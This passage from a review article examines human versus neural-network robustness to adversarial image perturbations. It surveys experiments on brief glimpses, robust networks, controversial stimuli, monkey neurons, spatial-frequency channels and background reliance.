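where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If someone misreads 1% of the versions of a CIFAR-10 picture with σ = 0.1, this distance is 0.23. That is less than half the usual ℓ2 budget, although the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. But the bound concerns noisy pictures, not clean ones, and it says nothing about a viewer who never errs, so only experiments can determine how fragile people are on ordinary photographs.

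### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, showed people pictures that fooled ten convolutional networks at once. A perturbation that fools many networks usually fools others too, so it seemed the kind most likely to affect people. The researchers also added a layer to each network that blurs the picture away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. The perturbation limit was 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet.

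The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that cut visual processing short. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped some perturbations upside down before adding them to the picture. Flipping preserves a perturbation's size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The upright perturbations fooled two networks outside the original ten on 57% to 89% of pictures, and the flipped ones on at most 1.5%.

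People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues, who republished the data, estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), or 0.66 standard deviations. In another condition, with a budget of 40/255, both available answers were wrong. For example, participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

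With no time limit on the cat and dog task, people recognised the true class of most pictures. Their error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may come from large perturbations hiding important parts of the picture.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people are more robust when they look longer because the brain has many feedback connections, and a brief glimpse leaves little time to use them. The networks they attacked only pass information forward. If feedback makes people robust, a difference in architecture would explain part of the gap. But a longer look also gives people time to gather more evidence from the picture and think about it, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

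### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can tell what a network has mistaken a picture for. In eight experiments, 1,800 people viewed five sets of adversarial images. The first experiment used abstract patterns that a network had classified as everyday objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Participants chose between the network's label and a label from another pattern, and picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another group chose a label for each pattern from a list of 48, and 90% of its members matched the network more often than chance.

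Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. For example, a round, golden pattern looks more like a bagel than like most other objects. When they controlled for factors such as which images and answer options were used, agreement dropped to near chance.

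Even without this objection, the experiments reveal little about non-robust features, because the patterns were plainly visible and many were not made by altering a photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher tiny changes spread over every pixel. They suggest this may be because the eye has limited resolution and contrast sensitivity, not because of how people recognise objects. If so, part of human robustness would come from the eye filtering its input. Such a filter protects only against the perturbations it removes, and an attacker who knows about it can try coarser ones, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their blurring layer.

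### Choosing between two altered copies

Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller perturbations, with maximum sizes from 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they wanted. Each trial showed two copies of one photograph with different perturbations, and participants picked the copy that looked more like a given class. Both copies showed the same object, so the object couldn't determine the choice, and even a weak effect of the perturbations could be detected. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments.

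| First copy | Second copy | Choices that followed the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to look more like a cat to networks | The same cat, perturbed to look less like a cat | 53–55% |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object with that perturbation mirrored | 55–57% |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object, perturbed towards "truck" | 55–57% |

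The classes in the table are examples, and the percentages are 95% confidence intervals for the average over all budgets. The third experiment asked people odd questions, such as which of two photographs of an omelette looks more like a cat. Their answers about the same pair depended on which class the question named, so they were not simply picking the more distorted copy.

The effect was reliable even at 2/255, but it was tiny. In the third experiment, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials at this budget. A network that was not used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3%. A standard model of such choices assumes the observer compares two noisy internal signals and picks the stronger one. Under this model, the perturbations shifted the network's signals about 20 times as much as people's, relative to the noise. Lapses of attention could explain a small part of the difference.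 When people classified perturbed pictures one at a time, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255.

These results do not establish that people rely on non-robust features, because a small perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly. The random-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues had the same loophole. In the two-number example, an attacker can move the robust feature x₁ from 1 to 0.9 or to 1.1. An observer who relied only on x₁ could tell the two copies apart and would find the one at 1.1 more typical of its class, yet would label both correctly. To show that people rely on a feature an attacker can reverse, an experiment has to change the labels people give.

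People seem to pick up something meaningful in perturbations from ordinary networks. But this signal moves their choices by only two percentage points when nothing else distinguishes the pictures, so it probably contributes little to how accurately they classify photographs.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from transformers and convolutional networks. When participants saw one of each at 16/255, they found the transformer perturbation more convincing on about 61% of trials. Convolutional networks resemble the anatomy of the visual cortex more closely than transformers do, so the sensitivity that people and networks share probably does not come from a shared architecture. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks have both learned the same subtle statistics of natural images.

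### Perturbations from robust networks

The effect on people can be much larger when the perturbations come from an adversarially trained network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used four versions of a ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. One was trained normally and the other three adversarially, with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers used each network to perturb photographs from nine groups of animals, then showed each image to online participants for 200 milliseconds and asked which group it belonged to.

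Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, even at an ℓ2 length of 30. At the same length, perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When these perturbations were aimed at a particular group, people chose that group 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real photograph from the target group, within the same budget, had no such effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

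A length of 30 is large by the standards of robustness benchmarks. Each picture has 150,528 values, so a length of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255 in each value. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows a length of at most 6.1, about a fifth as much. The experiment therefore does not show that people would fail the standard ImageNet test.

It does suggest that the best robust networks and people are closer than results on clean pictures and ordinary attacks imply. Gaziv and colleagues tested the perturbations on a second network with the same architecture and training as the attacked one but a different random start. People needed about twice as large a perturbation as this network to reach the same error rate. The perturbations weren't computed for either of them, but they were probably better suited to fooling the second network, because it resembles the attacked one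 much more than a person does. The true difference in robustness may therefore be less than twofold.

Adversarial training probably matters because it stops the network from relying on fragile patterns that people ignore. An attacker then has to change something that also affects people.

### Attacks on neurons in monkeys

Experiments on monkeys come closer to a direct attack, because researchers can fit a network to recordings from one animal's neurons. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) report that Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) found neurons in the monkey visual system to be about as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as the corresponding units of adversarially trained networks. Those networks also predicted very small perturbations that had unexpectedly strong effects on the neurons.

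In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tried to control the activity at several recording sites at once in three macaques. The sites, usually ten per experiment, were in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. On the first day, the researchers recorded responses to ordinary photographs. Overnight, they fitted a network to these responses and used it to compute perturbations for new photographs. They might design a perturbation to raise the activity at one site while leaving the others unchanged. They tested the perturbed photographs on the second day.

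In one example, a site's activity ranged from 54 to 294 spikes per second across the unmodified photographs and averaged 514 across the perturbed versions, although the researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible. In experiments that targeted combinations of ten sites, activity moved in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, about 2.5 times as far as it moved in unintended directions. The network had predicted a larger and more precise effect, so even these perturbations were only partly tailored to the animal. Reznik and colleagues also cite Prince and colleagues (2026), in which adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary networks did.

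Gaziv and colleagues measured neural activity, not what the monkeys perceived or chose. A decision may draw on many neurons, so a large change in ten of them need not alter it. In an earlier experiment, which Veerabadran and colleagues describe, Yuan and colleagues (2020) altered pictures using a network fitted to neurons that respond to faces. The altered pictures affected the choices of both monkeys and people, but the alterations were not subtle.

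If single neurons really are no more robust than the units of a robust network, people's stable perception must come largely from how the brain combines their signals. Robust networks might then already have features that are robust enough, but use them less well than the brain does.

### People on the benchmark's own images

Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on the pictures and attacks that the leaderboard uses to score networks, which none of these other experiments did. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three people classified the attacked versions of these pictures without a time limit and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. They also classified the clean versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts pictures, classified the attacked versions too.

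On average, people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked pictures correctly, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would also be right about the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, which gives an estimated accuracy of (7,371 + 1,675)/10,000, or 90.46%. This is close to the plateau that their scaling law predicts for networks.

Some of the pictures were hard even before the attack. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, which implies that they mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the clean ones, depending on whether the 25% means percentage points or a relative drop. Errors at that rate would account for 3 or 4 of the nearly 10 points that people lose.

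To identify invalid pictures, Bartoldson and colleagues combined the answers of the three people and GPT-4. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. The paper's summary gives a somewhat higher figure, 10%, but that is people's error rate. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

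The two published human scores also make it possible to work out how people did on each group of pictures:

| Attacked pictures | Number | Network correct | Average person correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 | 7,371 | 7,371 (assumed) |
| Network wrong, picture valid | 1,902 | 0 | about 1,574 (83%) |
| Network wrong, picture invalid | 727 | 0 | about 101 (14%) |
| All pictures | 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
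| All valid pictures | 9,273 | 79.49% | 96.46% |

People score about 17 points higher than the network, whether or not invalid images are included. Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about 6 points, so these images help explain why neither people nor networks reach 100%, but they explain almost none of the gap between people and networks.

The 96.46% is probably too high, because the same answers determined both which pictures were valid and how well people did on them, so pictures that most people got wrong dropped out of the test. A fairer comparison would use one group to judge validity and another to measure accuracy. There were also only three raters, all members of the research team who already knew CIFAR-10. They received full credit for 7,371 pictures they never saw. If they had mislabelled 2% of those, their overall accuracy would be 89.0%.

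A larger problem is that these were transferred attacks, aimed at the network. GPT-4, which also faced only transferred attacks, labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 pictures correctly. That gives it 85.31% by the same calculation, almost 12 points above the most robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this does not make GPT-4 more robust, since nobody had attacked it directly. When McDonald and colleagues directly attacked the original LLaVA, another model that accepts pictures, they completely defeated it.

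A model that a direct attack would probably defeat therefore also shows more than two thirds of people's advantage over the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that 90.46% is an upper bound on human robust accuracy. The gap would disappear if an attack designed for people could fool them on another 17% of the pictures, but nobody knows whether such an attack exists.

Invalid images also seem to occur with other networks. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) concerns networks that combine predictions from several resolutions, like the one Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed. It argues that an earlier attack brought such a network's accuracy close to zero only by using perturbations well above the stated budget. In preliminary results with attacks that stayed within 8/255, the network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100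 was above 20%. The paper also reports, from informal observation rather than a controlled experiment, that these attacks' successful perturbations "not infrequently" changed what people saw.

### Did the viewer err, or did the picture change?

When people call a perturbed picture of a horse a dog, they may be relying on non-robust features, or the perturbation may have turned it into a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a cat so that it resembles a dog even after a long look, although the cat's whiskers and part of the original outline of its head are still visible. They ask whether the result is objectively a dog or a cat that fools people. The altered picture doesn't record a real scene, so there is no object to check the answer against.

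If a change within the budget reverses people's labels, the function they compute is by definition not robust at that budget, whether the viewer is wrong or the picture now belongs to a different class. The distinction affects what a network should do. A network could outperform people by using the whiskers if the viewer is wrong, but if the picture's class has changed, the benchmark's label is no longer correct.

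People's responses can help distinguish hasty mistakes from real changes of class. Hasty mistakes should become rarer when people have more time, as they did for most of Elsayed and colleagues' pictures. If a picture's class has really changed, the new label should persist and different viewers should agree on it. This fits the deceptive pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' test, which most people gave the same new label without any time limit. Gaziv and colleagues' results were stable between 100 and 800 milliseconds, which also suggests a real change of class, though less strongly, because even 800 milliseconds is a short look.

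These signs are not conclusive, because viewers also agree about many optical illusions, which persist however long they look. A ruler can show that two lines that seem to differ in length are equal, but no similar test can show which class an altered photograph belongs to. Elsayed and colleagues therefore suggest studying tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematical questions.

### Networks that ignore changes people notice

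If a small perturbation can change what a picture shows, a network can also fail by keeping its answer. Reznik and colleagues cite a critique of adversarial training by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), who constructed perturbations that changed the class for human viewers but not for the network. They called the results invariance-based adversarial examples and found that making networks resist ordinary attacks can make them more prone to this failure.

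The conflict follows from the definition of robust accuracy. Suppose people see a horse in picture x and a dog in x + δ, and δ is within the budget. To count as robust on x, a network must label both pictures "horse", even though people see a dog in the second. More parameters or data cannot remove this conflict. In an extreme case, a budget of 0.5 on MNIST would let an attacker turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, and a perfectly robust network would have to give that square all ten labels.

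On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the conflict affects at least the roughly 280 deceptive pictures. The best network already gives the same answer as most people on these pictures, so it could raise its benchmark score on them only by disagreeing with most people.

Adversarial training may teach networks to ignore visible changes. Bartoldson and colleagues give an example in which the weaker attack used for training turns a horse into something between a horse and a dog, while the label remains "horse". A network that fits many such examples learns to call some dog-like pictures horses. This could explain part of the clean accuracy that robust networks lose, even if they have enough capacity to tell horses from dogs. Nobody has measured how many training images stop matching their labels this way.

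Tramèr and colleagues attribute excessive invariance to features that stay predictive even under changes large enough to alter the true class. For instance, if most horses in a dataset stand on grass, a green background predicts "horse" and is hard to erase with a small perturbation, so it counts as a robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. But a network that relied on the background would still classify the image as "horse" if someone edited the animal into a dog. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones that leave the label the same.

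## Do robust models use the same features as people?

A robust network and a person can give the same answer to an attacked photograph for different reasons. If robust networks fall short of human vision only because they are too small, they should use some of the features that people use, or coarser versions of them. They would then miss some things that people notice without reacting to things that people ignore, and larger robust networks would agree with people more often. If inductive bias or the training data causes the shortfall, robust networks may rely on features that people don't use at all, and making the networks larger may not make them more like people.

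### Where robust networks resemble people

Plotted as an image, the gradient of an ordinary network's loss looks like noise, while a robust network's tends to follow the outline and parts of the object. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi count such "perceptually aligned gradients" among the benefits of adversarial training.

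A similar difference appears when researchers try to reconstruct a photograph from a network's activations, as Ilyas and colleagues did to make their robustified training images. In another 2019 paper, Engstrom and colleagues found that the reconstruction usually resembles the photograph if the network is robust, but not if it is ordinary.

Two images that produce the same activations in a network are called metamers of that network. If people can't recognise a metamer of a horse photograph, the network must be ignoring something that people need to see a horse. Feather and colleagues (2023) found that people recognise the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often than those of ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues point out that, in the same study, the metamers people failed to recognise were mostly ones that other networks also failed to recognise. Much of what a network wrongly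 ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network.

Adversarial training also makes a network's early layers more like the visual area V1. Fewer of their units respond best to the finest detail, although the share is still much larger than among macaque V1 cells.

Robust networks also share more mistakes with people than standard networks do. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper measured error consistency, the tendency of a model and a person to misclassify the same images more often than their error rates would produce by chance. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's error consistency with people from 17.9% to about 24% on distorted photographs, sketches and silhouettes. It also raised the share of answers that followed an object's shape instead of its texture.

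Size had a mixed effect. Among networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, error consistency rose from 22.8% for a ResNet-18 to 23.9% for a ResNet-50 and 24.3% for a wider ResNet-50. We would expect this rise if capacity were a limit, but the differences are small. Among three robust transformers, the largest had the lowest error consistency, 22.7%, although it was the most accurate on most of the altered images.

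Adversarial training also made the networks less like people in some respects. On low-contrast images, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 84% to about 30%, while people averaged 66%. The smallest transformer's accuracy on images with only fine detail fell from 70% to 37%, compared with 46% for people. The ordinary ResNet-50's result shows that its architecture can express features that work on low-contrast images, but the network might still be too small to combine those features with robustness.

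All these comparisons show that robust networks share some features with people. They don't show how many other features the networks use. Finding those features requires images on which networks and people are likely to disagree.

### Images on which networks disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that two networks classify differently. A person cannot agree with both networks, so every answer is evidence against at least one of them. People judge the finished image, so the researchers don't need to assume, as they would in an ordinary adversarial test, that the perturbation leaves the true class unchanged.

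In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Golan and colleagues compared seven classifiers. For each pair, they started with random noise and changed the pixels until, for instance, one classifier detected a cat but no horse and the other a horse but no cat. Two groups of 30 people each rated 420 such images and 60 ordinary test photographs. Participants rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten classes, and could rate all ten zero.

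Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s predicted these ratings better than the ordinary classifiers did. The best predictor was JEM-20, a network trained both to classify images and to estimate how likely an image is to occur. But even JEM-20 predicted a person's ratings less well than the average of other people's ratings did.

JEM-20 predicted people's ratings better than an ordinary WideResNet with the same architecture. Its advantage must therefore come from its training or from the 20 steps of extra computation it performs on each image before answering, not from additional parameters. JEM-20 is not clearly better than adversarial training, though, because it and the robust networks did about equally well on the controversial images. Its lead came from the ordinary photographs.

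Golan and colleagues also tested whether a larger network would help on handwritten digits. A classifier that used features from a much larger network trained on ImageNet did no better than the best predictor, a generative classifier. Reznik and colleagues cite similar evidence from Jaini and colleagues (2024), who found that classifiers built from text-to-image generators made errors much like people's. These results suggest that the training objective matters, but the generative models also differ from the others in design and in how much they compute.

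### A test with robust ImageNet models

When Golan and colleagues paired two robust CIFAR-10 networks, people often could not recognise anything in the resulting images. Such an image shows that a network is overconfident, but not whether its boundary between cats and horses matches people's. Reznik and colleagues therefore restricted their search to images with object-like shapes.

They used BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, and searched over its inputs instead of over pixels. Each candidate input had 130 numbers, of which 128 controlled the generator's random variation and two controlled the mixture of two classes. For two classifiers f and g with different target classes A and B, the search minimised

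$$-\log f(A\mid x)-\log g(B\mid x)$$

This quantity approaches zero only if, for the same image x, f assigns class A a probability close to 1 and g assigns class B a probability close to 1. The search repeatedly generated 22 candidates, scored them and moved towards the better ones, without using gradients.

The four classifiers were a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L, all adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. They form six pairs, and the eight classes, which included lion, race car and container ship, give 56 ways to assign the two models in a pair different targets. Three images for each combination made 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Disagreements were easy to find, as the first 2,688 searches produced all but 17 of the images.

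Sixty people each classified 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two target classes without a time limit and marked each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often each predictor matched an individual's choice.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The four models | Images designed to divide that model from another | 48.6–51.3% |
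| The four models | Images designed to divide two other models | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust models | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average (range 60.7–73.2%) |
| Another participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other participants | Images targeting each of the four models | 85.0–86.8% |

The design guarantees that the agreement rates in the first row average 50% over all four models, however much or little the models have in common with people. The two target models always give opposite answers, so each person's choice matches exactly one of them, and their two agreement rates add up to 100%. The average therefore doesn't show that robust models are no better than a coin toss at predicting people's choices.

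For example, suppose each model agreed with people on 99% of the images BigGAN can produce, and the models made their mistakes on different images. The search would return only images on which the models disagree, so one of them would be wrong on each. Each model would be wrong on about half of these images and would again score about 50%, the same as models that had nothing in common with people.

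The models' individual scores could still have differed. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four models, with a realistic amount of variation, that model scored between 85% and 88%. The other three would have averaged about 38%. The real scores were all close to 50%, so none of the four models is much closer to people than the others on these images.

Ambiguous images don't explain the disagreements, because the four models still scored between 45.3% and 54.5% on images that all ten viewers classified the same way. One of the two models therefore contradicted a unanimous human judgement on every such image. A search can readily find these failures, but this result doesn't show how common they are among ordinary photographs.

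### A fairer comparison

Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard that they had not used to create or select the images. These models could have agreed with people on every image, so their average agreement was not forced to be 50%. The models were compared with individual participants, which is fairer than comparing them with the majority because a majority vote averages out individual quirks. Two people agreed on 81.3% of the images and a model and a person on 67.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing would give 50%, so the models' agreement with people was a little over half as far above chance as people's agreement with each other.

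The selection of images still favours people to some extent. The search looked for images on which robust networks disagree, but not for images on which people disagree. Some of the 17 models have nearly the same architecture as a target model, so they may share its mistakes. Reznik and colleagues mention Kriegeskorte's (2015) suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own weaknesses, which researchers cannot easily target. The 14-point difference holds for these images, but it is probably larger than it would be for images chosen without regard to how networks or people respond to them.

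Larger models did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues compared two measures of agreement with size, clean accuracy and robust accuracy across the 17 models, which had between 23 and 198 million parameters. The six rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant. However, with only 17 models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.5 to reach the usual threshold for significance, and the models also differed in training, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit of size.

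The models agreed with one another on 67.2% of the images, no more often than they agreed with people. If they all lacked the same human features, they would probably make the same mistakes and agree with one another more. But the experiment is poor at detecting a limit they all share, though it is good at detecting weaknesses of individual models. The search could not return an image on which both target models made the same mistake, so it would have missed most of the errors that robust models share.

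These images also lie far from the photographs used in adversarial training. The adversarial loss constrains the network's answers only within a small distance of each training image. Elsewhere, inductive bias determines which of many possible classifiers the network learns. Reznik and colleagues therefore do not regard the disagreements as failures of robustness in the usual sense. A larger network could express more of these classifiers, perhaps including the one people use, but the adversarial loss would not favor that one over the others.

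### How much detail each system uses

A picture can be split into coarse and fine detail by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across it. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which frequencies people and networks need to recognise objects. They showed 14 people and 76 networks grey, low-contrast photographs from 16 classes and added noise to one band of frequencies at a time. If noise in a band prevents recognition, the person or network depends on that band or at least cannot ignore it.

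Subramanian and colleagues measured how much noise in each of seven frequency bands lowered accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell curve to the seven results and took its width at half height as the width of the viewer's "channel". The human channel was one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency was twice its lowest. Earlier experiments had found a channel of similar width for reading letters and detecting stripes.

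The networks' channels were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so the highest frequency in a channel was about 5 to 64 times the lowest. Noise that is too coarse or too fine to affect people can therefore disrupt a network.

Adversarial training widened the channel further. Subramanian and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet-50 trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. Versions with larger budgets generally had wider channels and higher robust accuracy, though the version with a budget of 1 had the widest channel. The versions differed only in their budget, so the widening came from training. This widening is the opposite of what one would expect if robust networks used only a subset of human features, since their channels should then be no wider than the human one.

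The low contrast of the test images may exaggerate the effect. Gavrikov and colleagues found that robust networks do badly on low-contrast images even without noise. A network that barely recognises an image may fail after a little noise at any frequency, and the fitted curve would then be wide even if the network doesn't normally use all those frequencies.

The result may still be compatible with the finding that robust networks have more V1-like units. The V1 comparison measures which patterns excite individual units in early layers, while the noise experiment measures what disrupts the final answer. A network could have human-like early units but combine their signals in a way that leaves it sensitive to too many frequencies.

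Subramanian and colleagues suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. Across all 76 networks, those with narrower channels relied more on shape, as people do. But among the adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider channels, so narrowing the channel is an untested proposal.

### Features inside robust networks

The best support for a capacity limit comes from looking at individual parts of a network. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the convolutional networks AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They used Network Dissection, which compares the areas of an image that activate a channel (a set of units that apply the same filter across the image) with areas people have labelled "dog", "sky", "striped" and so on.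 It then gives the channel the best-fitting of about 1,400 labels.

The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more channels that detected colours than the ordinary version, and 34% more that detected textures. It had 20% fewer that detected whole objects and 26% fewer that detected parts of objects. The remaining object detectors also more often detected simpler things. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer channels for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Each of its channels also responded to fewer kinds of things, 22.4 on average instead of 26.1.

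Chen and colleagues argue that if each channel computes a simpler function, a robust network needs more channels than an ordinary one to do the same work. This would explain Xie and Yuille's finding that adversarial training benefits from large networks. It also fits the prediction that a network with too little capacity keeps fewer and coarser features. Many channels that could detect dogs in an ordinary network may have to detect simple, attack-resistant patterns in a robust one.

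But the same shift occurred without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues also examined the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on photographs repainted in random styles. Like the robust ResNet-50, it had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors than the ordinary version. When its developers trained it further on ordinary photographs, the number of object and part detectors rose again. The training images can therefore determine which features a network of fixed size keeps. Limited capacity could still contribute, since recognising repainted photographs may also require more of it.

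About 11% of the tested channels shifted towards colours and textures in AlexNet, 15% in GoogLeNet and 10% in ResNet-50. The shift does not seem smaller in the larger networks, although three architectures are too few to reveal a trend.

The labels can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues switched off channels one at a time and counted how many answers changed on Geirhos and colleagues' pictures with conflicting shapes and textures. In the robust AlexNet, the channels labelled as texture detectors mattered about as much for shape-based answers as for texture-based ones. A channel labelled "striped" might, for instance, respond to any long edge. A network that loses object detectors may also still recognise those objects, because later layers can combine simple patterns into more complex ones.

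### Reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can make networks depend more on "spurious" features, such as the water behind a duck. A spurious feature tends to occur with a label but doesn't determine it, whereas a "core" feature does. If robust networks kept only the most reliable human features, they should depend less on spurious ones.

They first studied linear regression, where the model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights θ. Only the core inputs affect y, but the spurious ones are correlated with them. For normally distributed data, the average loss under attack is

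$$\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

Here σ_θ² is the average squared error on clean data, ε is the attacker's budget, and ε‖θ‖_q is how far the attacker can move the prediction. The size of the weights, ‖θ‖_q, is their ordinary length for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack.

Suppose a model predicts y from a core input, which nearly equals y, and a spurious input, which almost always equals the core one. A model that uses only the core input has weights (1, 0), and an ℓ2 attack of size ε can move its prediction by ε. A model that uses both inputs equally has weights (½, ½), and the same attack can move its prediction by only 0.71ε. The second model is almost as accurate on clean data, so adversarial training favors it. Ordinary training would favor the first, because only the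 core input determines y.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, both models are equally easy to disturb, because both sets of weights add up to 1. But if the spurious input varies over a range three times as large, a weight of 1/6 has the same effect as 1/2 did before. The weights then add up to 0.67, so relying on the spurious input again makes the model harder to disturb. A background that is hard to erase might have this advantage.

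Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on photographs in which other researchers had replaced the background with one from the same class or from a random class. They measured how much accuracy dropped when the background came from a random class instead of the same class. The drop was larger than for an ordinary network in nine of the ten models trained against ℓ2 attacks and in five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks. For one ResNet-50 trained with a large ℓ2 budget, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

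A lack of capacity cannot explain the linear case. The model can ignore the spurious input by giving it a weight of zero, but using it lowers the adversarial loss. This happens because of the correlation in the training data, so breaking that correlation should help where adding parameters would not. The experiments on photographs are weaker evidence because the effect was inconsistent for ℓ∞ attacks, which most of the leaderboard's ImageNet results use. Moayeri and colleagues also didn't test people, who use backgrounds to recognise objects too. Their experiments therefore show that some robust networks use backgrounds more than ordinary networks do, but not whether they use them more than people do.

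### Whether human-like models are more robust

If people are robust because of the features they use, then networks that resemble people more closely should be harder to attack. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with 118 models and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a collection of tests that compare networks with biological vision. Some benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from primate visual cortex, others compare its choices with people's, and the rest measure accuracy on tasks such as recognising distorted images.

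Average scores predicted robust accuracy only weakly. Similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the differences between models. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant effect under the two stronger ones. Average accuracy on the other tasks explained up to 27%.

A few individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Two measure how well a network predicts neural responses to textures in V1 and in V2, the next visual area. Others measure how often it classifies images by shape when shape and texture conflict. But many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy under the stronger attacks. So a model's choices can become more human-like without the model becoming more robust, and the features that help against attacks may be only a small part of what the benchmarks measure.

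Hoak and colleagues used only weak attacks, with budgets of at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, so that the models' scores would differ instead of all falling to zero. The correlations might change at 4/255, where models without adversarial training usually fail completely. There were also 318 correlations, one for each of 106 benchmarks at each of three budgets, so some of the highest are probably partly due to chance.

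Hoak and colleagues also had to leave the models that imitate the brain most directly out of their comparison. AutoAttack would not run properly on these seven networks, which use the V1-like front end that Dapello and colleagues designed. Hoak's team suspects that this front end disrupts the gradients that attacks need, in which case earlier tests may have overestimated its robustness.

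## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

The differences between robust networks and people fit more than one explanation. A network that relies on the water behind a duck to recognize it may lack the capacity to represent a better cue, or it may have learned the cue that its training rewarded. Six experiments could tell these explanations apart. Researchers have carried out parts of three, and the other three are proposals.

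| Experiment | Status | If capacity is the limit | If training misses the features | If people use non-robust features | If invalid images cause the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure accuracy on attacked training images as networks grow | Partly done | Small networks fail under every training method, and larger ones fail less | Some training methods succeed where others fail | No prediction | Errors gather on pictures that no longer show their label |
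| Build images with a known robust and accurate rule | Partly done | No network of practical size computes the rule | A network can compute it, but training ends elsewhere | Training finds the rule | Training finds the rule |
| Train on human judgements or brain recordings | Judgements: proposal. Recordings: done, mostly with small budgets | Little gain without a larger network | Large gain at the same size | The gain stops where people fail | Agreement with people rises, but the benchmark score hardly does |
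| Remove non-robust features from pictures and test people | Proposal | People stay accurate | People stay accurate | People's accuracy falls | People stay accurate |
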